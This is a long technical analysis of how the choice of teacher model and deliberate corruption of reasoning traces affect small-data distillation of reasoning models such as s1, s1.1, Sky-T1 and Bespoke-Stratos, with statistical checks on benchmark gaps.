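The simplescaling model card for s1.1 also reports scores with budget forcing, in which the team appended "Wait" up to four times for both students. R1's advantage on AIME 2024 disappears, with both students at 56.7%. On the first half of AIME 2025, which has 15 questions, s1 solved four and s1.1 solved nine. These scores give only weak support to the idea that R1's traces had taught s1.1 to keep checking its work and that "Wait" made s1 do the same. The AIME 2024 evidence is a difference of two questions, and on AIME 2025 a wide gap remained despite the extra thinking.

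### Could the difference be luck?

Since both students took the same tests, the natural check is a paired sign test. It ignores every question that both students solved or both failed, and looks only at those where they differ. Suppose s1.1 alone solved $w$ questions and s1 alone solved $l$. If the teacher made no difference, each of these $n = w + l$ questions would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The two-sided p-value, the chance of a split at least this uneven, is

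$$p = 2\sum_{k=w}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, 2^{-n}.$$

On AIME 2025, s1 solved 8 questions and s1.1 solved 15, so $w - l = 7$. But many values of $w$ and $l$ give that difference:

| Solved only by s1.1 | Solved only by s1 | p |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.065 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.092 |
| 15 | 8 | 0.21 |

In the last row, the students solved none of the same questions, which is very unlikely because some AIME questions are much easier than others. The first three rows are plausible, and their p-values fall on both sides of the usual 0.05 threshold, so the published totals don't settle whether the gain is statistically significant. The per-question results would. A copy of the s1 project's README on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, links to the team's result files for all its evaluations.

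The same test gives little support to any of the other three differences on its own. With two questions won and none lost on AIME 2024, $p = 0.5$. On MATH500, s1.1 answered nine more questions correctly, but this is weaker evidence than nine wins and no losses, because two models that both score above 90% usually fail on somewhat different questions. With 20 won and 11 lost, $p$ is about 0.15. With 24 won and 16 lost on GPQA, $p$ is about 0.27.

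The four tests are more convincing together. They have 758 questions, and s1.1 solved 26 more of them than s1. If the students differed on 100 questions, with s1.1 right on 63 and s1 on 37, $p$ would be about 0.012. The 100 is a guess, and pooling counts a MATH500 question the same as a much harder AIME question. So R1's traces probably did help, though the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

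The sign test also treats each answer as fixed, though a second run might give a different one. In an appendix, Muennighoff and colleagues report that changing the batch size, or how they split the model across GPUs, shifted scores significantly, even with the same random seed and with the model always choosing its most probable next token. They generally ran their final evaluations at full numerical precision, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

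For a rough estimate of the variation between runs, suppose a student reliably solves or reliably fails 20 of the 30 AIME questions and has an even chance on each of the other 10. Its score then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10 \times 0.25} \approx 1.6$ questions, and the difference between two such students has a standard deviation of about 2.2. The two-question gap on AIME 2024 is less than one standard deviation, while the seven-question gap on AIME 2025 is about three. On these invented but reasonable numbers, rerunning the evaluation could easily erase the 2024 gap but probably not the 2025 one.

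Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) reports that scores on AIME 2025 varied widely between runs for every model tested, and that even two five-run averages can differ noticeably. For this reason, Vals AI, which evaluates language models, ran each model eight times on each year's contest. But extra runs only address variation in a given model's answers. Muennighoff and colleagues report one student per teacher, and a second student trained on the same traces with a different random seed might score a question or two higher or lower. A proper estimate would need several students per teacher and several runs per student.

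The OpenThinker-32B model card lists AIME 2024 scores of 36.0% for s1 and 64.7% for s1.1. That 28.7-point gap suggests a much larger teacher effect than the 6.7-point gap in the s1 paper. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so a score of 36.0% must be an average over at least five runs, which should make these figures steadier than those from a single run. Bespoke Labs, which announced OpenThinker-32B, had helped generate the R1 traces for s1.1, so the evaluators weren't completely independent. But they were promoting their own model and had no obvious reason to make s1.1 look good.

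The estimated benefit of R1's traces on AIME 2024 is zero, 6.7 or 28.7 points, depending on who ran the test and how. Most of the disagreement comes from s1's scores, which are 50.0% without budget forcing in one evaluation and 36.0% in another. Perhaps the student trained on Gemini's traces is more sensitive to the sampling settings, though neither team tested this.

### What else changed with the teacher

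Swapping the teacher changed every property of the traces at once, including correctness. Claude 3.7 graded 53.6% of Gemini's solutions as correct and 63.0% of R1's, so the student trained on R1's traces saw 94 more correct solutions.

That comparison probably understates R1's lead, because 384 of the thousand questions were chosen from those Gemini answered correctly. If we assume that R1 solved 95% of those 384, it solved about 43% of the rest, compared with about a quarter for Gemini.

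To remove the difference in correctness, an experimenter could train only on questions that both teachers answered correctly. s1K-1.1 has between 166 and 536 of these. *Learning to Reason* (2025) applies this filter in a much larger comparison of R1 and gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The traces still differ in other ways, such as length. R1's responses in that dataset average about 15,500 tokens and gpt-oss-120b's about 3,500.

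Length is the most obvious difference in s1K-1.1 too. Gemini's traces average about 5,000 tokens and R1's about 10,000. The longest traces differ even more, at 25,400 characters for Gemini and 80,300 for R1, according to a copy of the dataset's summary on Ecosyste.ms. The selection favoured Gemini here too, because the algorithm was more likely to pick questions on which Gemini had written a lot. On a random set of questions, R1's traces would probably be more than twice as long as Gemini's.

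Both students therefore trained on a thousand examples, but s1.1 trained on about twice as much text. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares the lengths of the two sets of traces and argues that R1's longer ones are more suitable for distillation because they lead to higher accuracy. It also argues that they make very small students more repetitive. Trace length is a reasonable guess about why s1.1 did better, but testing it would require training students on Gemini and R1 traces of similar length, which Muennighoff and colleagues don't report doing.

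The two teachers may also organise their reasoning differently. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) compares R1 with gpt-oss-120b and finds that R1 keeps starting new approaches, often repeating itself, so more of its trace is redundant. It also finds that the words in R1's traces that are hardest for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student to predict include "Perhaps", "Another", "Similarly" and "probably". Fine-tuning on R1's traces reduced the student's average loss on such words from 3.54 to 1.53, which corresponds to a rise in probability from about 3% to about 22%.

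These words mark the points where R1 considers an alternative or expresses doubt, and none of them is mathematical, so a good part of what the student learned was when to do those things. This fits the intermediate view. But the comparison doesn't include Gemini, so we can't tell from it whether a student learns the same habit less well from Gemini's traces. It also gives little evidence about the mathematical tokens, each of which may be easy to predict even when the student couldn't have found the whole argument alone.

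The choice of questions complicates the swap in another way. Let $G$ stand for Gemini, $R$ for R1, and $Q_G$ for questions chosen with Gemini's help. In the notation for accuracy after training, Muennighoff and colleagues measured

$$A(Q_G, R, B) - A(Q_G, G, B).$$

The missing counterpart uses $Q_R$, a thousand questions chosen from the same pool by the same rule but with R1's traces and answers:

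$$A(Q_R, R, B) - A(Q_R, G, B).$$

If the rule picks questions on which the selecting model writes especially useful traces, the first difference understates R1's advantage and the second overstates it. In that case, R1's traces worked better even on questions that suited Gemini. But the swap doesn't show how well R1's traces would work on a thousand questions selected without using a reasoning model.

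(The released s1K-1.1 dataset contains both sets of traces, which makes it convenient for further swaps but causes some confusion. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), for example, uses the Gemini and R1 traces together. When a later study trains a student on "s1K-1.1", the name alone doesn't identify the teacher.)

These results count against the strong version of the elicitation explanation, which implies that two sets of competent traces should work about equally well. On AIME 2025 they very likely didn't. A defender could reply that R1's traces are better at activating abilities the model already has, because they are longer and show more checking. That is possible, but then how the teacher works through problems would matter a lot, and the explanation would be hard to distinguish from the intermediate one.

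If fine-tuning works by distillation, the better teacher should produce the better student, and it did. On AIME 2024, Gemini scored 60.0% and R1 79.8%, a difference of about 20 points. Their students differed by 6.7 points without budget forcing, about a third as much, or by 28.7 points on the OpenThinker-32B card. These estimates are too far apart to show how closely the student's score follows the teacher's.

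### A thousand R1 traces against 800,000

DeepSeek had already trained a student of the same size, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, on about 800,000 examples. Muennighoff and colleagues list it at 49.6% on AIME 2025, compared with 50.0% for s1.1. On those figures, the extra 799,000 examples did not improve accuracy, which would be strong evidence for the early plateau that elicitation predicts.

However, the figures for the larger student are unreliable. In their main table, Muennighoff and colleagues give it 72.6% on AIME 2024, which is DeepSeek's own figure, but in the later table that contains the 49.6, they give it 58.3%. The student is half a question ahead of s1.1 by the lower figure and almost five questions ahead by the higher one.

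The 58.3% and the 49.6% may well come from the same evaluation, and the 72.6% comes from a different one. With 30 questions, it takes at least eight runs to get an average of 49.6%, which is 119 correct answers out of 240. Eight runs can also give 58.3%, with 140 correct answers, but they can't give 72.6%. Muennighoff and colleagues credit the AIME 2025 column of the later table to a public evaluation project called AIME-Preview. The 58.3% could also come from that project, though they don't confirm it.

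A gap of 14 points for one model on one test is large, but the evaluation settings could explain it. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), a study of how evaluation choices affect the scores of reasoning models, cites earlier findings that context length and sampling temperature can change results significantly. Context length seems a likely cause here, because a model that learned to write very long traces will lose points if the evaluator cuts it off before it answers.

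Other measurements also suggest that the later table underrates the larger student. *First-step Evaluation Report*, a log of evaluation runs, lists it at 57.7% on AIME 2025 and quotes 63% from Artificial Analysis, a company that publishes model comparisons. The log is a weak source by itself, but both figures are well above 49.6%. For AIME 2024, the OpenThinker-32B card gives 76.7%, close to DeepSeek's figure.

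| Test and source | s1.1 (1,000 examples) | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (about 800,000) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, Muennighoff and colleagues, later table | 56.7 | 58.3 |
| AIME 2024, DeepSeek | – | 72.6 |
| AIME 2024, OpenThinker-32B card | 64.7 | 76.7 |
| AIME 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues, later table | 50.0 | 49.6 |
| AIME 2025, *First-step Evaluation Report*, own run | – | 57.7 |
| AIME 2025, Artificial Analysis | – | 63 |

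The third row is probably the fairest comparison, because the same evaluators report both students. The student trained on the larger dataset scores 12 points higher there, a difference of between three and four questions. The apparent tie on AIME 2025 is between a single deterministic run of s1.1 and what looks like an average over eight runs by someone else.

The two students differ in their starting models as well as in the number of examples. DeepSeek started from the raw pretrained Qwen2.5-32B, while s1.1 started from the version that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that released models often differ in training data, reasoning style and computing budget all at once, so a comparison between two of them can't isolate one cause.

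The teacher also differed slightly. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reasoning traces among the 800,000 examples came from a checkpoint partway through R1's training, while Muennighoff and colleagues used the finished model. DeepSeek sampled many traces and rejected the bad ones, whereas s1K-1.1 keeps R1's wrong answers. The 800,000 examples include writing, translation and factual questions, so much of that data had little to do with mathematics. An experiment that held R1 fixed and varied only the number of mathematics traces could give a different curve.

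Even so, the first thousand traces clearly produce most of the gain. On AIME 2024, according to the OpenThinker-32B card's figures, s1.1 gained 76% to 80% as much as the student trained on the larger dataset, with about 0.1% as many examples. The range depends on which group's score for the starting model is used as the baseline.

A believer in elicitation would take the 76% to 80% as the latent ability and treat the rest as refinement. A believer in distillation would point to the 12 points the smaller dataset didn't produce, and add that the larger student, at 76.7%, had little room to improve because it had almost reached R1's own 79.8%. The intermediate view fits both numbers fairly well. A student could pick up R1's habits from a thousand traces, since every trace repeats them many times, and then need far more data to learn the mathematics it lacks. But the last 12 points might equally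 come from applying the same habits more reliably, in which case the extra examples gave the student practice and hardly any new mathematics.

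## Sky-T1, Bespoke-Stratos and larger comparisons of teachers

A teacher $T$ is strong if its own test accuracy $A(T)$ is high, and suitable for a starting model $B$ and questions $Q$ if the student it produces from them has high accuracy, $A(Q,T,B)$. Under the simplest distillation explanation, strong teachers should also be suitable. The swap between s1 and s1.1 fits this prediction, but with only two teachers, the order would be right half the time by chance. Larger experiments, some with three teachers and many evaluation runs, test the prediction better.

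### Two sets of 17,000 examples

In January 2025, two teams released 32-billion-parameter models that they had fine-tuned on about 17,000 traces each. According to NovaSky's *Sky-T1*, the announcement by a team at UC Berkeley, the teacher for Sky-T1-32B-Preview was QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke-Stratos* presents a second model, Bespoke-Stratos-32B, whose teacher was DeepSeek-R1. The two teams report these scores:

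| Test | Starting model | QwQ-Preview (teacher) | Sky-T1 (student) | R1 (teacher) | Bespoke-Stratos (student) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 50.0 | 43.3 | 79.8 | 63.3 |
| MATH500 | 76.2 | 85.4 | 82.4 | 97.3 | 93.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 45.5 | 52.5 | 56.8 | 71.5 | 58.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 40.8 | 56.3 | 56.8 | – | 75.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 9.8 | 17.1 | 17.9 | – | 26.2 |

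(LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.) R1's student solved six more AIME questions and 53 more MATH500 questions than QwQ-Preview's student. The MATH500 difference is far too large to be explained by chance in the choice of questions.

Bespoke Labs says it followed NovaSky's recipe apart from three changes. Only one of them was the teacher, so this is not purely a teacher swap, although it looks like one.

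The questions came from the same sources. NovaSky used 10,000 mathematics problems from NuminaMATH, 5,000 coding problems from two public collections, and 1,000 science and puzzle examples from an earlier open project called STILL-2. Both teams discarded wrong solutions, but they checked the mathematics differently. NovaSky used fixed rules to extract each answer and compare it with the reference. Bespoke Labs found that these rules often failed to read correct answers, so it used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, instead. That raised the share of mathematics solutions it could keep from 25% to 73%. The final sets may therefore contain different questions, and R1's student was probably trained on more problems with answers in awkward formats.

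The other change is more worrying. NovaSky had GPT-4o-mini rewrite QwQ-Preview's traces into a tidier format, which made code and answers easier to extract, while Bespoke Labs did not rewrite R1's traces. The Sky-T1 student therefore never trained on its teacher's original traces. GPT-4o-mini isn't a reasoning model, and it may have cut much of the checking and backtracking.

There is some evidence that it did. In *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025), Sky-T1's correct answers on AIME 2024 averaged 1,802 tokens and s1's averaged 5,048. Students tend to copy the length of their training traces, so the rewritten traces were probably short. GPT-4o-mini's editing, rather than any weakness of QwQ-Preview, may therefore explain part of the gap between Sky-T1 and Bespoke-Stratos.

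Sky-T1 and Bespoke-Stratos seem to have used the same training setup. NovaSky fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the same starting model as s1 and LIMO, for three passes over the data. Bespoke Labs doesn't name the starting model of its 32-billion-parameter version, but it refers readers to NovaSky's code for training and evaluation, so it presumably used the same one.

The scores are also uncertain. When Guha and colleagues averaged over repeated samples, Sky-T1 scored 30.7% on AIME 2024, about four questions below the published 43.3%. They give no such average for Bespoke-Stratos-32B, whose score might also fall. On MATH500, NovaSky reported 76.2% for the starting model, but Muennighoff and colleagues measured 84.0%. Against that higher baseline, Sky-T1 would show no gain on the test.

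If we take the published AIME scores at face value, each student covered a similar share of the distance from the starting model to its teacher:

$$\frac{43.3-16.7}{50.0-16.7} \approx 0.80, \qquad \frac{63.3-16.7}{79.8-16.7} \approx 0.74.$$

The distillation explanation predicts this, since the student with the better teacher had more room to improve and improved more. The GPQA scores don't show the same pattern. R1 leads QwQ-Preview there by 19 points, but their students are only 1.3 points apart, and Sky-T1 scores above its teacher. Both training sets had few science examples, so R1's student had little chance to learn from R1's greater knowledge of science.

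### QwQ and R1 on fixed questions

In *Klear-Reasoner*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2025) at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, ran a cleaner comparison of teachers. They had three models answer the same set of questions from the OpenThoughts collection: QwQ-32B (the successor of QwQ-32B-Preview), the original DeepSeek-R1 of January 2025, and the updated R1 released that May. They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on each set of answers.

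| Teacher | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 62.7 | 53.1 | 44.4 |
| R1, January version | 67.7 | 50.0 | 50.9 |
| R1, May version | 73.5 | 64.6 | 53.1 |

Su and colleagues call the May version of R1 the strongest of the three teachers, and its student scores highest on every test. They conclude that teacher quality is a bottleneck and that QwQ-32B gives the weakest results. The second conclusion is wrong for AIME 2025, where QwQ-32B's student scores three points higher than the January R1's.

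Before rounding, all six AIME scores are multiples of 1/480, so they are probably averages over sixteen runs on 30 questions. Given the earlier estimate of variation between runs, the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of roughly two points. The May version's lead of about 11 points over QwQ on both contests is much larger. The order of QwQ and the January R1 is less certain, especially since a second training run could shift either score.

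The comparison between the two versions of R1 is the most useful. Two releases of one model probably write more alike than models from different companies do, so a difference between their students is more likely to reflect the teachers' strength. The later version's student scored 5.8 points higher than the earlier version's on AIME 2024 and 14.6 points higher on AIME 2025. The comparison still isn't a pure test of strength, because the later version may also write longer traces, and Su and colleagues don't report the lengths.

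Guha and colleagues got a different ranking. They ran more than a thousand experiments on how to build a reasoning dataset, changing one step at a time, and tested the choice of teacher last. For each teacher, they produced 31,600 examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. QwQ-32B was the best teacher for mathematics, code and science, although its own average over twelve tests was lower than R1's. They list among their main findings that a better model is not necessarily a better teacher.

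The paper's data support that finding, but the comparison of QwQ with R1 is a poor example of it. R1 leads overall by 65.3 to 64.2, mostly because of science, where it averages 83.0 on two tests and QwQ averages 67.5. A second table in the paper lists what is apparently the same R1 at 63.4, below QwQ, because its score on one coding test is much lower there. In mathematics, QwQ matches or slightly beats R1 on every test.

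The third teacher, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter reasoning model Phi-4-reasoning-plus, is more informative. Each student trained on its teacher's mathematics traces, and the averages below cover AIME 2024, MATH500 and AMC 2023 (another high-school contest).

| Teacher | Teacher's maths average | Teacher on AIME 2025 | Student's maths average |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 89.2 | 62.7 | 71.6 |
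| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.1 | 60.0 | 64.8 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 85.4 | 68.0 | 49.0 |

The teachers and their students rank in the same order on these three tests, but the gaps differ greatly in size. Phi-4 scores less than four points below QwQ, while its student scores almost 23 points below QwQ's. Phi-4 is very good at math, yet fine-tuning on tens of thousands of its traces raised the student's average by about three points, from about 46%. On AIME 2025, which nobody used to choose the recipe, Phi-4 is the best of the three teachers.

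Guha and colleagues don't explain why students learned so little from Phi-4's mathematics traces. They sampled from all teachers with the same settings, which may have suited some better than others. The cause is easier to guess for code. Phi-4 often leaves out the tags that show where a program begins and ends, so the grading software can't find the program and marks the answer wrong. The student trained on its code traces scored 0.5% on code, compared with about 17% before training. It almost certainly learned to leave out the tags too, which evidently hid coding ability it already had.

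The student trained on QwQ's mathematics traces averaged 53.2% on the science tests, compared with 46.7% for the one trained on R1's, even though R1 is much better at science. The advantage of QwQ's traces therefore can't have come from superior knowledge of science. They probably provided a more usable way of working, as the intermediate view holds. The benefit didn't extend to code, where the QwQ student scored 10.9% and the R1 student 14.9%.

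### Three teachers, all with verified answers

Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison, in *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*. They gave the same 1.89 million queries to DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B-A22B (a large model from Alibaba) and AM-Thinking-v1, their team's own 32-billion-parameter model. Each teacher retried a query until an automatic check accepted its answer. The team then fine-tuned the Qwen2.5-32B base model separately on each teacher's accepted answers and averaged each resulting model's AIME score over 64 answers per question.

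| Teacher | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | Tokens per example | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-Thinking-v1 | 84.3 | 72.2 | 98.4 | 65.9 | 3,757 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 79.4 | 62.2 | 93.9 | 59.6 | 4,197 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.9 | 52.8 | 95.8 | 57.0 | 3,785 | 2.9 |

On AIME 2025 the best and worst students are 19 points apart, although both learned only from answers that had passed the check. Different shares of correct answers can't explain that gap. (A trace can still reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and for conversation the check was only another model's rating.)

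The results table has no scores for the teachers themselves, so it can't show whether AM-Thinking-v1 was also the strongest of the three. It was presumably stronger than R1 at competition mathematics, since its student scored 84.3% on AIME 2024 and R1 itself scored 79.8%, but this doesn't settle whether it was stronger than Qwen3-235B. The team also had an interest in its own model doing well, and it filtered each teacher's traces with a different perplexity threshold, so the datasets differ in more than their teacher even though they share the same queries.

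Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to some language model. For a trace with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p(t_k \mid t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})\Big).$$

A value of 2.5 means that the scoring model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. Tian and colleagues scored the traces with a separate 32-billion-parameter model and take AM-Thinking-v1's low value as a sign of quality. The low value may instead reflect how well the traces fit the student, because if a model of the student's size can predict the text well, the student needs only small changes to imitate it.

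This result is some evidence against one version of the distillation explanation. If students gained mainly by absorbing material they couldn't have predicted, the most surprising traces should have helped them the most, but the least surprising traces did. Three teachers are too few to support a firm conclusion, however. R1's traces have a slightly lower perplexity than Qwen3's, but R1's student is worse on three of the four tests.

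### What makes a teacher suitable

If "teacher quality" means that the teacher's answers are correct, it seems to matter less than one would expect. When Guha and colleagues removed mathematics answers that a GPT model judged wrong, the student averaged 61.4%, compared with 64.8% for a random selection of the same size. Su and colleagues got almost the same AIME 2025 score from training on correct traces only (32.3%) as from training on a mixture of correct and wrong ones (32.5%). On AIME 2024, wrong answers lowered the score when the questions were easy and seemed to help slightly when they were hard. Most of s1K's questions are hard, which may be why its many wrong traces did no obvious damage.

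But these students have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Guha and colleagues also removed the correctness filter from an earlier dataset, OpenThoughts-114k, and trained students of two sizes. Removing the filter raised the smaller student's average score from 41.9% to 45.0% but lowered the 32-billion-parameter student's from 64.5% to 62.1%. Students the size of s1 may therefore benefit somewhat more than smaller ones from a teacher that is usually right.

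A student can also become more accurate than its teacher. In a legal test, Guha and colleagues had R1 judge whether Supreme Court opinions were conservative, liberal or neither, and it was right 73.9% of the time. They asked it five times about each of 2,000 training cases, kept the traces that agreed with the majority, and trained a 7-billion-parameter student on them. The student's accuracy rose from 27.1% to 81.9% without any expert labels. A majority vote is usually more reliable than a single answer, so the student learned from R1's better judgements. This works well for a classification with three possible labels, but is less promising for an AIME problem that the teacher almost always gets wrong, because the majority answer, if there is one, will often be wrong too.

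There is stronger evidence that trace length matters. Guha and colleagues took 12,000 examples averaging 11,593 tokens and discarded every trace longer than 8,192. The remaining traces averaged 4,775 tokens, and the student's score on AIME 2024 fell from 34.0% to 22.0%. Stricter limits lowered it further. Some of the loss must come from having fewer examples, and some from losing the hardest questions, which tend to have the longest traces. Still, the result is a reason to suspect that R1's longer traces helped s1.1 and that the rewriting hurt Sky-T1.

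In the comparison by Tian and colleagues, the best teacher had the lowest average trace length, so longer traces aren't always better. Its mathematics traces varied more in length, with many under 1,024 tokens and many over 10,240. Its student wrote about 18,200 tokens per question on AIME 2025 and only 3,500 on MATH500. Perhaps the student had learned to judge how much work a problem needs. Average trace length doesn't measure this, and a teacher that writes at length about everything gives its student fewer examples of when to stop.

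Style covers the other visible features of a trace: how it begins, when it checks a step, and how it marks its answer. *Style over Substance* (2025) reports that traces from a weaker model gave comparable results when their style was consistent, which is direct evidence against ranking teachers by strength alone. Phi-4's missing code tags show that copying style can also do harm. The student picked up its teacher's habits whether or not they were useful, and this one ruined its score.

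The effect of a trace depends on the student as well as the teacher. Guha and colleagues found that QwQ's student scored 6.8 points higher than R1's in mathematics. Su and colleagues used questions from the same collection, but their QwQ student scored five points lower than the R1 student on AIME 2024 and three points higher on AIME 2025. One group trained an older Qwen model already tuned to follow instructions, and the other trained a newer base model. Alibaba made QwQ and both groups' students, so a shared developer can't explain the disagreement. Testing whether the difference in students explains it would require training both student models on both sets of traces.

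If we judge a teacher's suitability by how well its student does, using suitability to explain the result is circular, so we need a measure that can be taken before training. The natural candidate is the perplexity of the teacher's traces under the starting model, though the figures from Tian and colleagues give it mild support at best. Very low perplexity can't be ideal, because a student's own unfiltered text is highly predictable to it and teaches it nothing. The best traces are presumably ones that the student wouldn't write itself but can still follow.

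This evidence partly supports and partly weakens the elicitation explanation. A teacher that does better because of its fit and style could be activating what the student already knows, and Phi-4 shows that a strong teacher's text is not enough by itself. But the May version of R1 beat the January version by a wide margin on fixed questions, and it is hard to attribute all of that to a style that suits the student better.

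### From a million examples to a thousand

These experiments used far more text than s1 did. One pass over AM-Thinking-v1's traces covers roughly 7.1 billion tokens, about 1,500 times as many as s1K contains. A student model can learn a lot of mathematics from that much text, so a large gap between teachers at that scale may partly reflect differences in their mathematical knowledge. If a thousand traces mostly pass on the teacher's habits, as the intermediate view holds, the effects of trace length and style should carry over to small datasets better than the effects of knowledge.

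The comparison by Guha and colleagues is closer to s1 than its 31,600 examples suggest. They sampled 16 answers to each mathematics question, generated 63,200 answers, and trained on half of them, so the whole set probably covers only about 4,000 distinct questions. They also tested successive versions of their recipe at sizes from 316 to 31,600 examples. The later versions, including the one with QwQ as teacher, generally did better across that range, though less clearly in science. At least in mathematics and code, then, the choice of teacher seems to matter even when the dataset is small.

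The two 17,000-example models may not be far from a thousand-example fine-tune either. In an early run, NovaSky trained on only 3,000 to 4,000 mathematics problems and reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, the same as the final model. Adding code lowered the score to 36.7%, and the team needed harder mathematics problems to restore it. With R1 as the teacher, s1.1 reached 56.7% with a thousand examples and Bespoke-Stratos reached 63.3% with seventeen times as many, a difference of two questions. These two models were also trained on different problems.

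Differences in starting model are a bigger obstacle. Only the comparison between Sky-T1 and Bespoke-Stratos appears to use the same starting model as s1, and it is the least controlled of the comparisons here. Guha and colleagues and Su and colleagues trained student models about a quarter of that size, and small students sometimes don't benefit from strong teachers at all.

Fortunately there is a direct check. Guha and colleagues (Muennighoff is one of them) supply the scores that the s1 paper left out for Claude 3.7 as a teacher:

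| Teacher for the s1K questions | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.7 | 95.4 | 63.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Claude 3.7 | 40.0 | 87.0 | 51.5 |

Claude was clearly the worst teacher of the three. Its student solved 30 fewer MATH500 questions than Gemini's, and the sign test would give $p \approx 0.004$ even in the least favourable case, where the two students never failed the same question. The scores for Gemini's student match those that Muennighoff and colleagues obtained with budget forcing, and it isn't clear whether Claude's student was also tested that way. But Gemini's student scores higher than Claude's even without budget forcing.

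In mathematics, the ranking matches the teachers' strength fairly well. Claude scored 51.3% on AIME 2024, below both R1 and Gemini, with the largest thinking budget that Guha and colleagues tried. The ranking doesn't match on GPQA, where Claude reached about 76%, slightly above R1, but its student scored 51.5%, hardly better than the 49.0% that Muennighoff and colleagues measured for the starting model.

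The choice of teacher can matter a lot even at a thousand examples. Claude's traces raised the starting model's AIME score by four questions and its MATH500 score by three points, a modest gain given that Claude was one of the leading models of early 2025. Like the gap between s1 and s1.1, this result counts against the strong version of the elicitation explanation, unless Claude's traces were too short or too polished to elicit the model's existing ability. Comparing the lengths of the three sets of traces would be an easy first test of that possibility.

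## Training on traces that have been deliberately altered

A teacher swap changes everything about the traces at once. An experimenter can instead keep one teacher's traces and damage them in a single respect. If a student gains as much from traces with wrong facts, then it wasn't gaining from the facts in the intact ones. Let $T'$ stand for teacher $T$'s traces after the alteration. The share of the gain that the student keeps is

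$$s = \frac{A(Q,T',B) - A(B)}{A(Q,T,B) - A(B)}.$$

A value near 1 means the alteration removed little that the student needed. A value near 0 is harder to interpret, because training on the altered text may itself make the student worse.

This kind of experiment is older than the thousand-example fine-tunes. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, trained three small models on commonsense questions with short explanations written by Mistral-7B-Instruct. Shuffling the words of the explanation cut GPT-2's accuracy on one test from 67% to 35% when the explanation came before the answer, but made almost no difference (71% and 70%) when it came after. A student that answers first never has to reason through the explanation. The traces in s1 and LIMO come before the answer, so one would expect the order of their contents to matter.

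### Wrong facts and broken order

The main study is by Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, which is the academic paper behind Sky-T1. They used the same starting model as s1 and LIMO, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The teacher for the altered traces was QwQ-32B-Preview, and the intact set had 4,618 of its correct mathematics traces. (They also trained students on DeepSeek-R1's traces, but didn't alter those.)

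An invented example shows the two main kinds of damage. The task is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 20 that are not multiples of 5.

| Intact | One number corrupted | Steps reordered |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers from 1 to 20 add up to 210. | The numbers from 1 to 20 add up to 810. | Wait, 20 is a multiple of 5 too, so they add up to 50. |
| The multiples of 5 are 5, 10 and 15, which add up to 30. | The multiples of 5 are 5, 10 and 15, which add up to 30. | So the answer is 210 − 50 = 160. |
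| Wait, 20 is a multiple of 5 too, so they add up to 50. | Wait, 20 is a multiple of 5 too, so they add up to 50. | The multiples of 5 are 5, 10 and 15, which add up to 30. |
| So the answer is 210 − 50 = 160. | So the answer is 210 − 50 = 160. | The numbers from 1 to 20 add up to 210. |

The middle column contains a false statement, but a reader can still follow the method. The last column has the same sentences as the first in a different order, so "Wait" no longer corrects anything and the answer comes before the numbers it depends on.

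Li and colleagues changed the content of the traces in three ways. They replaced the correct traces with an equal number of QwQ-Preview traces that ended in a wrong answer. They replaced 20%, 50% or 100% of the digits with random ones, and 70% in one version. They also had GPT-4o-mini find sentences with phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me verify", then removed some or all of those sentences.

To change the structure, they had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct cut each trace into steps wherever the reasoning backtracked, checked itself or otherwise changed course. They then altered 33%, 67% or 100% of the steps by deleting them, replacing them with random steps from other traces (which they call insertion), or shuffling their order. They left the final written solution after the trace intact.

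The averages below cover AIME 2024, MATH500, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems.

| Training traces | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Average | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 16.7 | 84.8 | 54.2 | – |
| Intact | 40.0 | 89.2 | 66.3 | 100% |
| Wrong final answers | 30.0 | 88.6 | 63.1 | 73% |
| 50% of digits replaced | 36.7 | 87.6 | 64.2 | 83% |
| 70% of digits replaced | 30.0 | 85.6 | 62.0 | 64% |
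| 100% of digits replaced | 0.0 | 5.4 | 2.7 | below start |
| All reflection phrases removed | 33.3 | 86.6 | 63.0 | 72% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 26.7 | 82.0 | 57.2 | 25% |
| All steps shuffled | 23.3 | 81.8 | 56.1 | 16% |
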